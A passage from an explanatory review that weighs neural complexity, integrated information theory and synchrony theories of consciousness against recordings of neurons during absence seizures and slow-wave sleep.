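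They also proved that a large system cannot come near the limit if its units are statistically interchangeable. This result fits Tononi's emphasis on specialised groups of neurons.

These scores are meaningful only with a specified time scale, because H(X) depends on what counts as a state. The two invented neurons in the introductory table would behave like two of the identical units if the time bins are wide, and like two nearly independent units if they are narrow.

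### What integrated information theory changed

Neural complexity can be high even in a system of unconnected parts, which is a problem for a theory of unified experience. For example, eight on-off units could form four independent pairs, with the two units in each pair always matching. Their neural complexity, C, is 6.0 bits, well above the score for eight identical units. Buzzi and Zambotti showed that the size-adjusted measure adds up across independent systems. Two people in separate rooms would therefore have a higher score together than either has alone, though nobody thinks they share a single experience.

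Integrated information theory, which Tononi set out in 2004, replaces the average over all subsets with the weakest link. The measure is called Φ (phi), and in its 2004 form it is calculated as follows:

1. Divide a group of elements into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A with random noise, so that B receives every possible input from A, and measure how much information B's responses carry about that noise.
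3. Do the same from B to A and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the group, and find the division across which the least information passes. To choose it, divide each result by the maximum entropy of whichever part has less, since small parts cannot exchange much information anyway.
5. The undivided result for that weakest link is Φ.

Tononi calls a group a complex if its Φ is above zero and it does not lie inside a larger group with a higher Φ. He identifies the complex with the highest Φ in the brain as the basis of a person's consciousness. Like the camera chip, the four unconnected pairs as a group have a Φ of zero, because a cut between pairs severs no connections.

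The injected noise is as important as the weakest link, because it makes Φ a measure of what a system's parts can do to one another, whereas C measures the activity the system happens to produce. Tononi imagines a second brain in which electrodes make every neuron fire exactly as the neurons in your brain do, but whose synapses are blocked. The two brains would have the same neural complexity and the same synchrony on every measure. According to Tononi, the second brain would be unconscious, because its neurons have no effect on one another. He also accepts that a brain in which no neuron fired, but every neuron was ready to respond, would be conscious. A synchrony theorist who cares only about when neurons fire would have to conclude that the brain driven by electrodes is conscious and the silent one is not.

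Tononi calculated Φ for small simulated networks. Each element added up its weighted inputs and random noise. He fixed the total strength of each element's incoming connections so that he could compare different wiring patterns.

| Simulated network | Φ (bits) |
|---|---|
| 8 elements, connections optimised for high Φ | 74 |
| 8 elements, the same amount of connection spread evenly | 20 |
| 8 elements, the same amount of connection in four separate modules | 20 in each module |
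| 24 elements in three weakly linked modules, like the cerebellum | 20 in each module, 5 for the whole |
| 16 elements in two linked "hemispheres" | 72 when linked, 61 in each after the link is cut |

In the optimised network, each element had a different set of connections and could reach every other element. With uniform connections, the elements still influenced one another but were no longer specialised, and Φ fell by almost three-quarters. Φ stayed above zero, as C does for identical units.

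These results illustrate the theory but do not test it, since Tononi chose the first network for its high Φ. They also apply only indirectly to seizures, because making connections uniform changes a network's wiring, whereas a seizure starts and stops within seconds while the wiring stays the same. Tononi and his colleagues have since redefined Φ, so the 74 and 20 bits are not comparable with later values. The 2004 version measures a network's capacity to integrate information, and their 2014 version describes the causal powers of a system in one particular state.

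Tononi does give synchrony a role. He thinks the elements that matter may be small columns of cortical neurons rather than single cells, because a column whose neurons fire together can affect the rest of the brain more than scattered firing can. Synchrony might also alter how strongly one area influences another. The selective version of the synchrony theory would have to explain what more, if anything, synchrony does once differentiation is required.

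Tononi expects Φ in the brain to peak over intervals of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, a slower time scale than most synchrony theorists have in mind. Within a tenth of a millisecond, no signal from one half of the brain could affect the other, so Φ would be zero. After a second or more, the effects of any particular input would have faded. A gamma cycle is at the fast end of the range Tononi expects, and a spike-and-wave cycle is near the slow end. Tononi can therefore argue that a seizure shrinks the brain's repertoire without claiming that neurons fire together within gamma cycles.

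### Counting configurations in brain recordings

Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. There are 127 ways to divide a network of 8 elements in two, but more than 10²⁹ ways to divide one of 100 elements, and the calculation also requires injecting controlled noise into each part. Tononi acknowledged that researchers would have to use approximations. One approach, the perturbational complexity index, scores the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Another uses ordinary recordings.

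In 2016 a group that included the Toronto neuroscientist José Luis Perez Velazquez published a method based on counting pairs of synchronised channels. A follow-up by the same group, Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues (2017), in *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity*, explains the method and adds a second measure. The researchers calculate phase locking between every pair of channels in one-second windows, using the square root of the index γ described earlier. They call a pair "connected" if its phase locking exceeds a threshold. If p of the N possible pairs are connected, the number of ways to arrange that many connections is:

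W = N! / [p! (N − p)!]

The entropy S is the natural logarithm of W. Four channels, for example, form six pairs. If none or all of them are connected, only one arrangement is possible and S is 0. If three are connected, 20 arrangements are possible and S is about 3.0. S is highest when half the pairs are connected, so very widespread synchrony and very little synchrony both give low scores.

The 2017 paper draws on recordings from only 27 people: ten with seizures, five recorded both asleep and awake, two in a coma and ten healthy controls. Some recordings came from scalp EEG, others from electrodes inside the skull or from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Entropy was highest when people were awake and alert, and lower in generalised seizures, coma and slow-wave sleep. Too many pairs were connected in seizures and coma, and sometimes too many and sometimes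 too few in sleep. The differences were largest at low frequencies, and the researchers tested nothing above 35 Hz, so these results provide little evidence about gamma.

This entropy is a weaker measure than its name suggests, because W counts the ways p connections could be arranged, not the arrangements that actually occurred. A brain stuck in one arrangement with half its pairs connected would get the highest possible score. The score also depends on the threshold, which the researchers set at the average phase locking of artificial comparison signals. Unrelated channels should pass such a threshold about half the time, so they would also score close to the maximum. The Hamming code, whose pairs are uncorrelated, would score near the maximum with this threshold and zero with a strict one.

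The group's second measure avoids the first of these problems. It treats the whole pattern of connected and unconnected pairs at each moment as a letter, and the score is higher when the resulting string is harder to build by copying earlier stretches. A pattern that stays the same or repeats regularly scores low. The number of possible patterns grows so fast with the number of channels that the researchers used at most 20, which already make 190 pairs.

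On this measure, complexity fell in seizures and coma. In a patient with absence epilepsy, the fall was clearer when the calculation included both hemispheres than when it included only the right one. The most informative case is that of a patient with frontal lobe epilepsy whose seizure began about 320 seconds into the recording. The patient remained conscious until the seizure spread at about 350 seconds, and complexity at 5 Hz dropped only then. The timing suggests that the drop accompanies the loss of consciousness, not just abnormal activity somewhere in the brain. But because the seizure became widespread at the same time, this single case cannot show whether the patient lost consciousness because complexity fell or because the seizure spread.

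The sleep results were less clear. In slow-wave sleep, complexity was consistently reduced only at low frequencies, and in REM sleep it was about as high as in waking, or higher. The REM result fits the differentiation theory, because people dream in REM sleep. To explain the slow-wave result, Mateos and colleagues think the sleeping brain may be processing information unconsciously, and they suggest that their measures may reflect healthy brain dynamics in general "rather than consciousness as such". Some of the sleepers may also have been having experiences, since people woken from slow-wave sleep sometimes report them. Because the researchers compared sleep stages rather than sleepers' reports, their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

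### Objections to complexity as a mark of consciousness

Different measures of complexity can give different results for the same kind of brain state. O Nualláin and Doris judged their patient's seizure more complex than waking or sleep, whereas Mateos and colleagues found less complexity in seizures. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the seizures, recordings and calculations all differed. But a theorist who could choose the measure after seeing the data could make almost any seizure look simple or complex. For a fair test, researchers would have to fix the measure, frequency and time scale in advance.

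Very simple systems can also have high neural complexity. Eight switches wired as a Hamming code come close to the highest neural complexity possible for eight units, and nobody supposes that they feel anything. Large systems with nearly maximal complexity don't have to resemble brains either. Buzzi and Zambotti built theirs by choosing a sparse set of allowed states at random, and they left open whether any biologically plausible process could produce such a system. A defender can reply that neural complexity is only a necessary condition, or that it is useful mainly for comparing different states of the same brain. On either reply, high complexity is not sufficient for consciousness, and the theory has the same gap between necessity and sufficiency as the synchrony theories.

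Tononi gave a bolder answer in 2004. He accepted that any physical system has experience to the extent that it integrates information, whatever it is made of, and that consciousness therefore exists to some degree in most natural and artificial systems. Systems with very high Φ would be rare, because they need an unusual combination of specialisation and integration. His position is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test. A simple device with a high Φ and no sign of experience would no longer count against the theory, because Tononi would accept that the device was conscious.

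The theory makes different predictions about people from a synchrony theory. Tononi predicts that seeing blue depends on neurons that are silent at the time. If surgeons could remove the inactive neurons that contribute to seeing red, the person would still respond to blue but experience a less specific colour, perhaps like what someone with colour blindness sees. If they also removed the neurons for shapes, sounds and thoughts, the experience would fade altogether, even if the blue-selective neurons kept firing in perfect synchrony. No one can carry out this experiment, but temporarily disconnecting inactive neurons would be a step towards it.

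Absence seizures are a less direct test, because Tononi's explanation of them rests on the same premise as the objection to synchrony, that firing during these seizures is nearly synchronous over much of the cortex. Such firing would leave the brain with few distinct states. If recordings show that many neurons fire out of step or hardly at all, a seizure may still reduce differentiation, but the eight identical units will be a poor model of how it does so.

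## Are neurons really synchronised in an absence seizure?

Both the argument against sufficiency and Tononi's explanation of absence seizures assume that neurons across much of the cortex fire together. Researchers have tested this assumption by recording individual neurons in awake rodents during seizures. On average, these neurons fire about as much as usual or less, and how synchronous they look depends on the brain region and the time scale.

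### How the cortex and thalamus sustain the discharge

The spike-and-wave discharge involves three groups of neurons. Relay neurons in the thalamus excite the cortex, and neurons in the deep layers of the cortex excite the thalamus in return. Neurons in the reticular thalamus, a thin layer around the rest of the thalamus, receive excitation from both and inhibit the relay neurons. Crunelli, Lőrincz and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical and experimental insight into pathophysiology, comorbidity and therapy of absence seizures*, reviewed recordings from awake animals, which suggest that each cycle runs as follows:

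1. Neurons in the deep cortex fire at about the time of the EEG spike and excite both the relay neurons and the reticular neurons.
2. The cortex has stronger connections to the reticular neurons than to the relay neurons. The reticular neurons respond with bursts of action potentials, which inhibit the relay neurons.
3. This inhibition leaves the relay neurons only a narrow window around the EEG spike in which to fire. Those that do fire send a volley of action potentials back to the cortex.
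4. Most of the cortical and relay neurons then fall silent during the slow wave, until the cortex fires again.

Each relay neuron fires irregularly and is silent in many of the cycles, but the group still sends the cortex a volley in every cycle. If each of 1,000 relay neurons fires once in a random fifth of the cycles, the cortex receives about 200 action potentials per cycle, and rarely fewer than 175 or more than 225.

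In an older account, based on slices of thalamus kept alive in a dish, the relay neurons play a more active role. They have T-type calcium channels, which become available only after inhibition has lowered the neurons' voltage. When the inhibition fades, the channels open and the neurons fire a "rebound" burst. The burst excites the reticular neurons, which inhibit the relay neurons again, so the thalamus can oscillate without the cortex. The main drug for absence epilepsy, ethosuximide, blocks these channels.

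Cian McCafferty and others tested this account in a 2018 experiment, described by Crunelli and colleagues, by blocking T-type channels in one place at a time in rats with absence seizures. Blocking them in the reticular thalamus or in the cortical area where the seizures begin greatly reduced the seizures. Blocking them in the relay neurons that serve that area affected neither the seizures nor the rhythm of the thalamic output, so rebound bursts in those neurons are not essential, at least in this strain.

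### Where the discharge starts

According to the cortical-focus theory, seizures start in a small area of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, and then draw in the thalamus. In rats, activity in the part of this area that serves the face leads the thalamus for the first half-second of a seizure. After that, either can lead in any given cycle. Silencing neurons in the deep layers of the area abolishes the seizures. Crunelli and colleagues considered it settled that the seizures start in the cortex.

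*Midline thalamic neurons show early hypersynchrony during absence seizures in mouse models* (Dulko, Kilianski and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of single neurons, reopened the question of where absence seizures start. It found neurons in some thalamic nuclei firing rhythmically up to 500 ms before the discharge appeared over the motor cortex. Electrodes next to these neurons often showed no clear wave at the time, so the recordings of summed activity on which the cortical-focus theory largely rests could have missed the early firing. Within each cycle, neurons in the somatosensory cortex also fired later than those in several other structures. Stimulating the middle of the thalamus at 6 Hz for one second could start a seizure, and stimulating it at 100 Hz could end one.

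These results do not show that seizures begin in the thalamus, because the early rhythm also appeared in parts of the cortex, and in other experiments low-frequency stimulation of the somatosensory cortex started seizures too. Hull, Denomme and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism*, question whether there is a single starting point. They recorded from 16 cortical regions in another strain of mice and found that motor and face areas joined the seizure within the same cycle, in no detectable order. They then fitted equations to the recordings and used them to simulate seizures. Coupling between regions was the only type of interaction whose removal abolished the simulated seizures.

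*Unraveling seizure interruptions* points out that theories of absence seizures disagree about where the seizures start, but all give crucial roles to both the cortex and the thalamus. The objection to synchrony theories depends on what neurons do once a seizure is under way, so it doesn't require settling where the seizure starts.

### Most neurons do not fire more than usual

Rodents' spike-and-wave discharges, at 5 to 11 Hz, are faster than people's, and some researchers have doubted that they are seizures. Even wild-caught rats have brief discharges. McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, therefore tested whether rats from a strain bred for absence seizures stop responding during the discharges. Demanding tasks tend to prevent the seizures, so the team used quiet tones with long gaps between them.

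Fourteen rats learned to lick a spout within 10 seconds of a tone to get sugar water. They responded to 88% of tones between seizures, 0.4% during seizures and 78% just afterwards. Another 27 rats licked a spout that gave rewards at unpredictable times. They averaged 0.54 licks per second outside seizures and 0.007 during them. The rats kept licking during about 5% of seizures, and these seizures were shorter and had weaker discharges. Children's responses also vary from seizure to seizure, so the rats are a reasonable model of unresponsiveness. However, unresponsiveness alone does not prove that experience has stopped.

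In the same strain, average firing fell from 4.5 to 3.5 action potentials per second in the somatosensory cortex and from 13.2 to 9.1 in the thalamus. Neurons fired more than usual around the EEG spike and less than usual during the wave, and the loss outweighed the gain. At about seven cycles per second, a cortical neuron fired only once every two cycles on average. McCafferty and colleagues sorted the neurons into four patterns:

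| Firing during the seizure | Cortical neurons | Thalamic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Lower throughout | 37% | 47% |
| Brief peak at the start, then normal | 28% | 17% |
| No clear change | 26% | 32% |
| Higher throughout | 9% | 4% |

The visual cortex showed a larger and more uniform drop. In *Asynchronous suppression of visual cortex during absence seizures in stargazer mice*, Meyer, Maheshwari and colleagues (2018) studied mice with a single mutation that causes frequent seizures. They used a microscope to watch 1,366 neurons containing a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as happens when a neuron fires. During seizures, about 82% of the neurons became less active, 6% became more active and 12% did not change. Of the 88 inhibitory neurons whose type the researchers identified, 84 also became less active, so those types did not cause the drop by firing more.

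Dulko and colleagues found only slightly lower firing in most of the structures they recorded. In *Heterogeneity of ictal firing during generalized seizures in the awake cortex*, Sere, Nagy and colleagues (2026) found an exception in the cortical areas where seizures are thought to start. Of the 52 neurons they recorded there, 42% fired more during seizures, 33% fired less and 25% did not change, so the average stayed about the same.

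None of these studies supports the word "high" in Tononi's description of the firing as "high and synchronous". Recordings from anaesthetised animals fit his description better, because most types of neuron in the circuit fire strongly in each cycle under anaesthesia. But the recordings from awake animals are the relevant ones, because an anaesthetised animal cannot show whether a seizure takes away its awareness.

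### Many neurons follow the rhythm, but unevenly

Neurons can fire less often and still fire together. McCafferty and colleagues found that "rhythmicity", the regularity of the intervals between a neuron's action potentials, rose by about 60% in the cortex and 67% in the thalamus. This does not establish synchrony, because two neurons can each fire at perfectly regular intervals but always at different times. Their plots of firing around the EEG spike are better evidence, because they show that all four groups of neurons fired most around the spike. However, these plots are averages, so they do not show which neurons fired in the same cycle.

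Sere and colleagues measured how closely neurons followed the rhythm using vector strength. This is the square root of the phase-locking index γ, applied to the timing of action potentials within a cycle, so it also runs from 0 to 1. All the pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, followed the rhythm to some extent. Vector strength was 0.59 for those that fired more during seizures but only about 0.2 for the others. Some inhibitory neurons fired rapidly and showed almost no preference for any point in the cycle.

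If the action potentials follow a bell curve around the preferred point of a 7 Hz cycle, a vector strength of 0.59 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 ms, and 0.2 to about 41 ms. Even in the neurons that followed the rhythm best, the action potentials were therefore spread over much more than one 40 Hz gamma cycle.

Different structures also fire at different points in the cycle. In one of the two strains Dulko and colleagues studied, neurons in part of the thalamus and in the hippocampus fired just before the EEG spike, while reticular neurons fired mostly during the wave. Neurons in the basal ganglia, a group of structures below the cortex, did not follow the rhythm to a statistically significant degree. A seizure therefore produces a repeating sequence of activity in much of the brain, and the neurons involved do not all fire at once.

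### Why one study found less correlation and another found more

Comparing neurons with one another tests synchrony directly, and two of the studies that did this seem to contradict each other. Meyer and colleagues found that the average correlation between pairs of neurons in the visual cortex fell from 0.16 between seizures to 0.09 during them. They corrected for the lower activity, which would reduce the correlation by itself. Dulko and colleagues used fine probes to record about 2,000 neurons in 26 brain structures of one mouse strain and 13 of another. Correlations rose during seizures for most pairs of neurons within a structure, and most of all in the thalamus. In the strain with 26 structures, they also rose between every pair of structures compared.

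Bin width could account for much of the disagreement. Meyer and colleagues counted activity in 200 ms bins, whereas Dulko and colleagues used 25 ms bins within structures and 50 ms bins between them. Suppose that a seizure has a 200 ms cycle and that two neurons each fire once in a random fifth of the cycles, always within the same 25 ms of the cycle. Neither neuron affects whether the other fires. The correlation between them depends on the bins:

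| Bin width | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.04 |
| 25 ms | 0.18 |
| 50 ms | 0.16 |
| 200 ms | 0 |

Bins of 25 or 50 ms separate the active part of each cycle from the silent part, so the two neurons appear correlated. A 200 ms bin contains a whole cycle, so it hides the shared rhythm and can show only whether the neurons tend to fire in the same cycles, which these two do not. The 5 ms bins give a low correlation because the neurons fire at random times within their shared 25 ms window.

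In the mice that Dulko and colleagues studied, a cycle lasted about 180 ms. The 200 ms bins in the visual cortex study were therefore too wide to reveal neurons firing together in each cycle. They could show whether neurons were active during the same longer periods, and this became less common during seizures. During a seizure, the same neurons could be less correlated in wide bins and more correlated in narrow ones.

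Bin width is probably not the whole explanation, because Meyer and colleagues also checked a shorter time scale. They recorded 16 neurons in the visual cortex with fine glass electrodes and compared 13,131 action potentials with the EEG in 20 ms bins. Only two neurons fired preferentially around the EEG spikes. The sample was small, and they tested for a departure from a bell curve, which is an indirect way to detect weak locking. Even so, the result shows no sign of a strong shared rhythm.

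The brain region probably matters too. Sere and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of the same strain of mice, where they expected seizures to start, and found that every pyramidal neuron followed the rhythm. The visual cortex lies much further back. The comparison is imperfect, because the motor neurons were in the deep layers and the 16 visual neurons were near the surface. The methods also favour different cells, since probes tend to miss neurons that seldom fire, as Dulko and colleagues acknowledge, while imaging picks up many of them.

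If neurons in the visual cortex do not fire together, something else must produce the large EEG waves recorded there. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the neurons' voltages rise and fall together without reaching the threshold for firing. This is plausible because an EEG mostly reflects postsynaptic potentials, but they did not measure the voltages of many cells at once. Crunelli and colleagues say the origin of these waves is unexplained.

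Dulko and colleagues found widespread but mostly small increases in correlation. The largest average increase between two structures was 0.28. In stargazer mice, only 6% of the correlations between structures exceeded 0.1. Units that are always in the same state, like the eight identical units used to illustrate neural complexity, would have a correlation of 1.

These correlations also don't show synchrony at the gamma time scale, because a 25 ms bin lasts as long as a whole cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm. Two neurons that always fired half a gamma cycle apart would fire in the same bin about half the time and so look partly synchronous. Dulko and colleagues used 5 ms bins to work out the order in which structures fire, but an average order does not show how precisely pairs of neurons fire together. It is still an open question whether gamma synchrony increases, decreases or stays the same during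 absence seizures.

### Synchrony over short and long distances

A seizure can also be synchronous over one distance but not another. In Hull and colleagues' mice, cortical signals were strongly correlated within the motor system and within the somatosensory system, and somewhat less so between the two. On average, the EEG spike reached the somatosensory cortex about 8 ms before the motor cortex. In 95% of cases, it arrived there between 20 ms before and 3 ms after it reached the motor cortex.

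These EEG spikes are precisely timed, but the firing of individual neurons need not be. Suppose 400 neurons in each region fire at times scattered around a common moment with a standard deviation of 20 ms. Each group's average firing time would vary by only about 1 ms from cycle to cycle. The two regions could therefore produce well-aligned EEG spikes even if the firing times of any two neurons, one from each region, were only loosely related.

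In people, most of the evidence comes from signals that sum the activity of many neurons. Glaba and colleagues found a large rise in phase locking between scalp electrodes, but electrodes that pick up signals from the same tissue can inflate this measure. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Phase Synchronization during Epileptogenesis in Amygdala-Kindling Mice* summarises earlier studies in which synchrony during seizures rose among neighbouring cortical regions but stayed the same or fell among distant ones. That paper concerns a different form of epilepsy, so it is only weak evidence about absence seizures, but it does show that synchrony can rise locally without rising across the cortex.

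Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, can help trace how a discharge spreads. *Ictal MEG-EEG Study to Localize the Onset of Generalized Seizures* describes seven patients with generalised epilepsy, three of whom had seizures while being recorded. The discharges appeared on all the sensors, but they started in particular parts of the cortex and took 27 to 60 ms to spread. At 3 Hz, that delay is 8 to 18% of a cycle, so the regions would still look roughly in step. At 40 Hz, it is between one and two and a half cycles. The idea that generalised seizures start on both sides of the brain at once comes from EEG descriptions that predate methods such as MEG, according to Aung, Tenney and Bagić (2022) in *Contributions of Magnetoencephalography to Understanding Mechanisms of Generalized Epilepsies*.

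Brain scans suggest that synchrony falls in some regions during human seizures, too. Crunelli and colleagues describe a study that measured phase locking between blood-oxygen signals in people with generalised spike-and-wave discharges. Phase locking rose in a network of frontal and parietal regions from about 10 seconds before a seizure. In a network at the back of the brain that includes the visual areas, it began to fall at least a minute before. Synchrony fell in the same part of the brain in mice, and Crunelli and colleagues think the two findings may be related. But blood-oxygen signals change over seconds, too slowly to follow single cycles, and they don't always reflect how much neurons fire. In McCafferty and colleagues' rats, the signal from the thalamus rose during seizures while its neurons fired less.

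### What "hypersynchrony" can mean in the argument

*Synchronization Implies Seizure or Seizure Implies Synchronization?* (Majumdar, Prasad and Verma, 2013) cites the standard definition of a seizure, which refers to "abnormal excessive or synchronous" activity, so activity that is excessive but not synchronous would qualify. The recordings support a narrower form of the argument's first premise, which is that in an absence seizure, neurons in much of the thalamus and parts of the cortex follow a shared slow rhythm more closely than usual, with their action potentials spread over tens of milliseconds. This counts as hypersynchrony because it is stronger and more widespread than the synchrony in normal waking activity. The evidence from single neurons comes entirely from rodents, since researchers cannot make such recordings in children during absence seizures.

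If awareness is lost in these seizures, the narrower premise still refutes the claim that any neural synchrony is sufficient for consciousness. It does not refute the claims about gamma synchrony and selective synchrony, because the studies did not measure whether pairs of neurons fired together within gamma cycles, or whether the groups that normally fire together for each stimulus still did so.

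Even the narrower premise does not hold in the visual cortex. A synchrony theorist could argue that visual awareness fades in a seizure because the visual neurons lose synchrony. However, the lower correlation in 200 ms bins is not evidence for this, since synchrony theories concern much shorter time scales.

Tononi also needs to revise his explanation that differentiation is lost because neurons all fire and fall silent together. Most neurons skip many cycles, and their firing patterns differ. Sere and colleagues found that the neurons that fired most between seizures still tended to fire most during them, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The shared rhythm may still reduce the number of states available to the brain, but showing this would require comparing patterns of activity across many neurons during and between seizures.

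## What kind of synchrony does deep sleep have?

Researchers can test the first premise of the argument against sufficiency more directly in slow-wave sleep than in absence seizures, because they have recorded single neurons in sleeping people. The recordings show strong synchrony within small regions, much looser synchrony between distant ones, and gamma rhythms that continue during deep sleep. Tononi and his colleagues attribute the loss of awareness to a failure of communication between regions.

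### One cycle of the slow oscillation

Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states*, explain the slow oscillation with two ingredients: neurons that excite one another, and a kind of fatigue that builds up as they fire. One cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. Some neurons start to fire, often in layer 5, one of the deep layers of the cortex. They excite their neighbours, and the network enters an up state.
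2. Excitation and inhibition stay closely balanced, which lets the neurons keep firing without the activity running out of control.
3. Firing raises the levels of sodium and calcium inside the neurons, and this opens potassium channels. Potassium flows out, lowers the neurons' voltage and makes them harder to excite. Synapses may also weaken with use.
4. When mutual excitation can no longer overcome the fatigue, the neurons fall silent. The faster they fired in the up state, the longer this down state tends to last.
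5. The potassium currents fade during the silence, and the network becomes ready for another up state.

Awake people have the same neurons and potassium channels as people in deep sleep, but different levels of neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how readily large populations of neurons respond. Two of them, acetylcholine and noradrenaline, suppress the potassium currents in step 3, so cortical neurons can fire without regular silences. Levels of both fall as a person goes to sleep. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues describe an experiment in which injecting a drug that mimics acetylcholine into the prefrontal cortex woke rats from general anaesthesia and reduced their slow waves.

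The slow oscillation, unlike the spike-and-wave discharge, can arise in the cortex alone. Even a slice of cortex kept alive in a dish produces it. In an intact brain, the thalamus still affects when the waves occur and how they spread, and some researchers think it helps start them.

### The cortex does not fall silent all at once

Tononi and Koch wrote that almost every cortical neuron takes part in the slow waves. But a neuron can take part in the oscillation without joining every wave, so this doesn't mean that the whole cortex switches on and off together.

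The waves also travel, as active neurons excite the tissue next to them, which excites the tissue beyond it. In people, the waves most often start near the front of the brain and move backwards. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues give speeds of 0.5 to 5 metres per second for people and monkeys. At those speeds, a wave would take between 30 and 300 ms to cross 15 centimetres of cortex. In anaesthetised rodents, the waves move at 10 to 40 millimetres per second, and nobody knows whether the species or the methods account for the difference.

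*Regional Slow Waves and Spindles in Human Sleep* (2011) measured how far each wave reaches. Nir, Staba and colleagues studied 13 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to prepare for surgery. Over a full night, they recorded electrical waves at 129 sites and the firing of 355 single neurons and 245 small clusters of neurons. They distinguished sleep waves from epileptic ones by checking whether an epileptic discharge had occurred in the preceding second.

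The average slow wave appeared at only 27% of a patient's recording sites, and 85% of the waves appeared at fewer than half. The count was generous, because waves at two sites counted as one if they arrived within 400 ms of each other. While neurons in one region were silent, neurons elsewhere were often firing.

Taller waves reached more sites, with a correlation of 0.79 between height and extent. A scalp EEG shows the tall, widespread waves best and can miss the small, local ones, so it makes the sleeping cortex look more uniform than it is. Widespread waves were more common early in the night, when people are most likely to report no experience on waking. But in the five patients whose slow waves clearly declined overnight, the average wave reached only 30% of sites early in the night and 25% later.

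Nir and colleagues recorded mostly from areas near the midline of the brain, and they included the lighter stage of non-REM sleep that precedes slow-wave sleep. In the deepest sleep alone, the waves may be more widespread than these averages suggest.

When a wave did reach several regions, it reached them at different times. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, fell silent on average 187 ms after neurons in the frontal cortex. Each site produced about 37 slow waves a minute, or one every 1.6 seconds, so the delay is about 12% of a cycle. The two regions are therefore loosely synchronized at the time scale of the slow wave, but at 40 Hz the same delay would span more than seven cycles.

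Even the ranking of sleep stages by synchrony depends on the measure. *Global field synchronization reveals rapid eye movement sleep* describes a measure of synchrony across the whole scalp, by which REM sleep is the most synchronised state. People have their most vivid dreams in REM sleep, so high synchrony on that measure does not abolish experience.

### Gamma rhythms continue in up states

Cortical neurons produce gamma rhythms during up states, the active phases of the slow oscillation. In *Synchronization of fast (30-40 Hz) spontaneous oscillations in intrathalamic and thalamocortical networks*, Steriade, Contreras and colleagues (1996) found short runs of these rhythms during up states in cats. When they stimulated a part of the brainstem that supplies acetylcholine, the runs became continuous. Waking therefore seems to prolong a rhythm that already occurs in deep sleep.

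The fast rhythms were synchronous only over short distances, or between directly connected parts of the cortex and thalamus. The slow rhythm was synchronous over much larger areas.

Similar rhythms occur in people. *Human Gamma Oscillations during Slow Wave Sleep* reports recordings from the scalps and brains of 20 people with epilepsy. Bursts between 30 and 120 Hz appeared in every region examined, mostly at the peak of the scalp wave that corresponds to the up state. Some bursts, especially in the temporal cortex, came in the opposite phase, which makes sense if one region can be active while much of the cortex is silent. Synchrony between sites again fell quickly with distance. In 2010, Michel Le Van Quyen's group had found that neurons fired much more during gamma bursts in human slow-wave sleep, another sign that the bursts belong to up states.

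Le Van Quyen, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *High-frequency oscillations in human and monkey neocortex during the wake–sleep cycle*, used denser electrodes, in grids of 100, with each grid covering a few millimetres of cortex. Surprisingly, over these short distances, gamma rhythms (30 to 50 Hz) in people and beta rhythms (15 to 30 Hz) in monkeys were more synchronous in slow-wave sleep than in waking or REM sleep.

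They also tested which neurons fired at a preferred point in the rhythm's cycle:

| Rhythm and type of neuron | Phase-locked when awake | Phase-locked in slow-wave sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma in people, inhibitory | 13% | 22% |
| Gamma in people, excitatory | 9% | 6% |
| Beta in monkeys, inhibitory | 4% | 42% |
| Beta in monkeys, excitatory | 2% | 28% |

In slow-wave sleep, inhibitory neurons followed fast rhythms recorded up to 3 millimetres away, and pairs of inhibitory neurons fired in synchrony. The researchers found no such long-range relations during waking. The rhythms travel at about 500 millimetres per second, so they cover 3 millimetres in 6 milliseconds, which is about a quarter of a 40 Hz cycle.

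However, Le Van Quyen and colleagues cite evidence from larger electrodes that gamma synchrony between more distant areas is lower in slow-wave sleep than in waking. It is also lower in REM sleep, which matches the finding in cats that Noreika used to argue against the claim that consciousness requires long-distance gamma synchrony.

Gamma synchrony over a few millimetres clearly survives in deep sleep. If awareness is absent during these up states, the results count against the claim that gamma synchrony is sufficient for consciousness. An up state lasting a second has room for 40 cycles at 40 Hz, which weakens a synchrony theorist's possible objection that each up state is too short. Singer reasoned that synchronised groups must be able to reorganise about four times a second, so several should have time to form in a second.

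She could make a better reply by pointing to the kinds of neuron involved. Excitatory neurons carry most signals from one cortical area to another. In people, a slightly smaller share of them followed gamma in deep sleep than in waking. A rhythm that mainly coordinates local inhibition may not bind the features of a scene. Singer's version of the theory also requires synchrony between distant areas, which seems to decrease in deep sleep. If the sleepers were unconscious, the recordings therefore refute the broad claim about gamma but not Singer's version of the theory.

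### Synchrony without communication

Two brain areas can have synchronous rhythms without affecting each other if a third area drives both, just as two radio-controlled clocks chime together because they follow the same signal. Every measure of synchrony captures only what neuroscientists call functional connectivity, a statistical relation between the activity of two areas. It does not capture effective connectivity, the causal influence of one area on another.

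Tononi's theory concerns how brain areas influence one another, which is why he thought a brain with blocked synapses would be unconscious even if electrodes made its neurons fire normally. To find out whether areas influence one another in sleep, an experimenter has to disturb one and see how the others respond. Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005) did this in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull. The pulse induces a current that makes neurons beneath the coil fire.

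Six people lay with their eyes closed and fell asleep while researchers stimulated the right premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, about every 2 seconds and recorded the response with 60 EEG channels. The pulses were too weak to make muscles twitch, and the researchers reduced the noise and skin sensation that the pulses caused. The participants did not notice the pulses, so the responses did not simply reflect awareness of a click or a tap.

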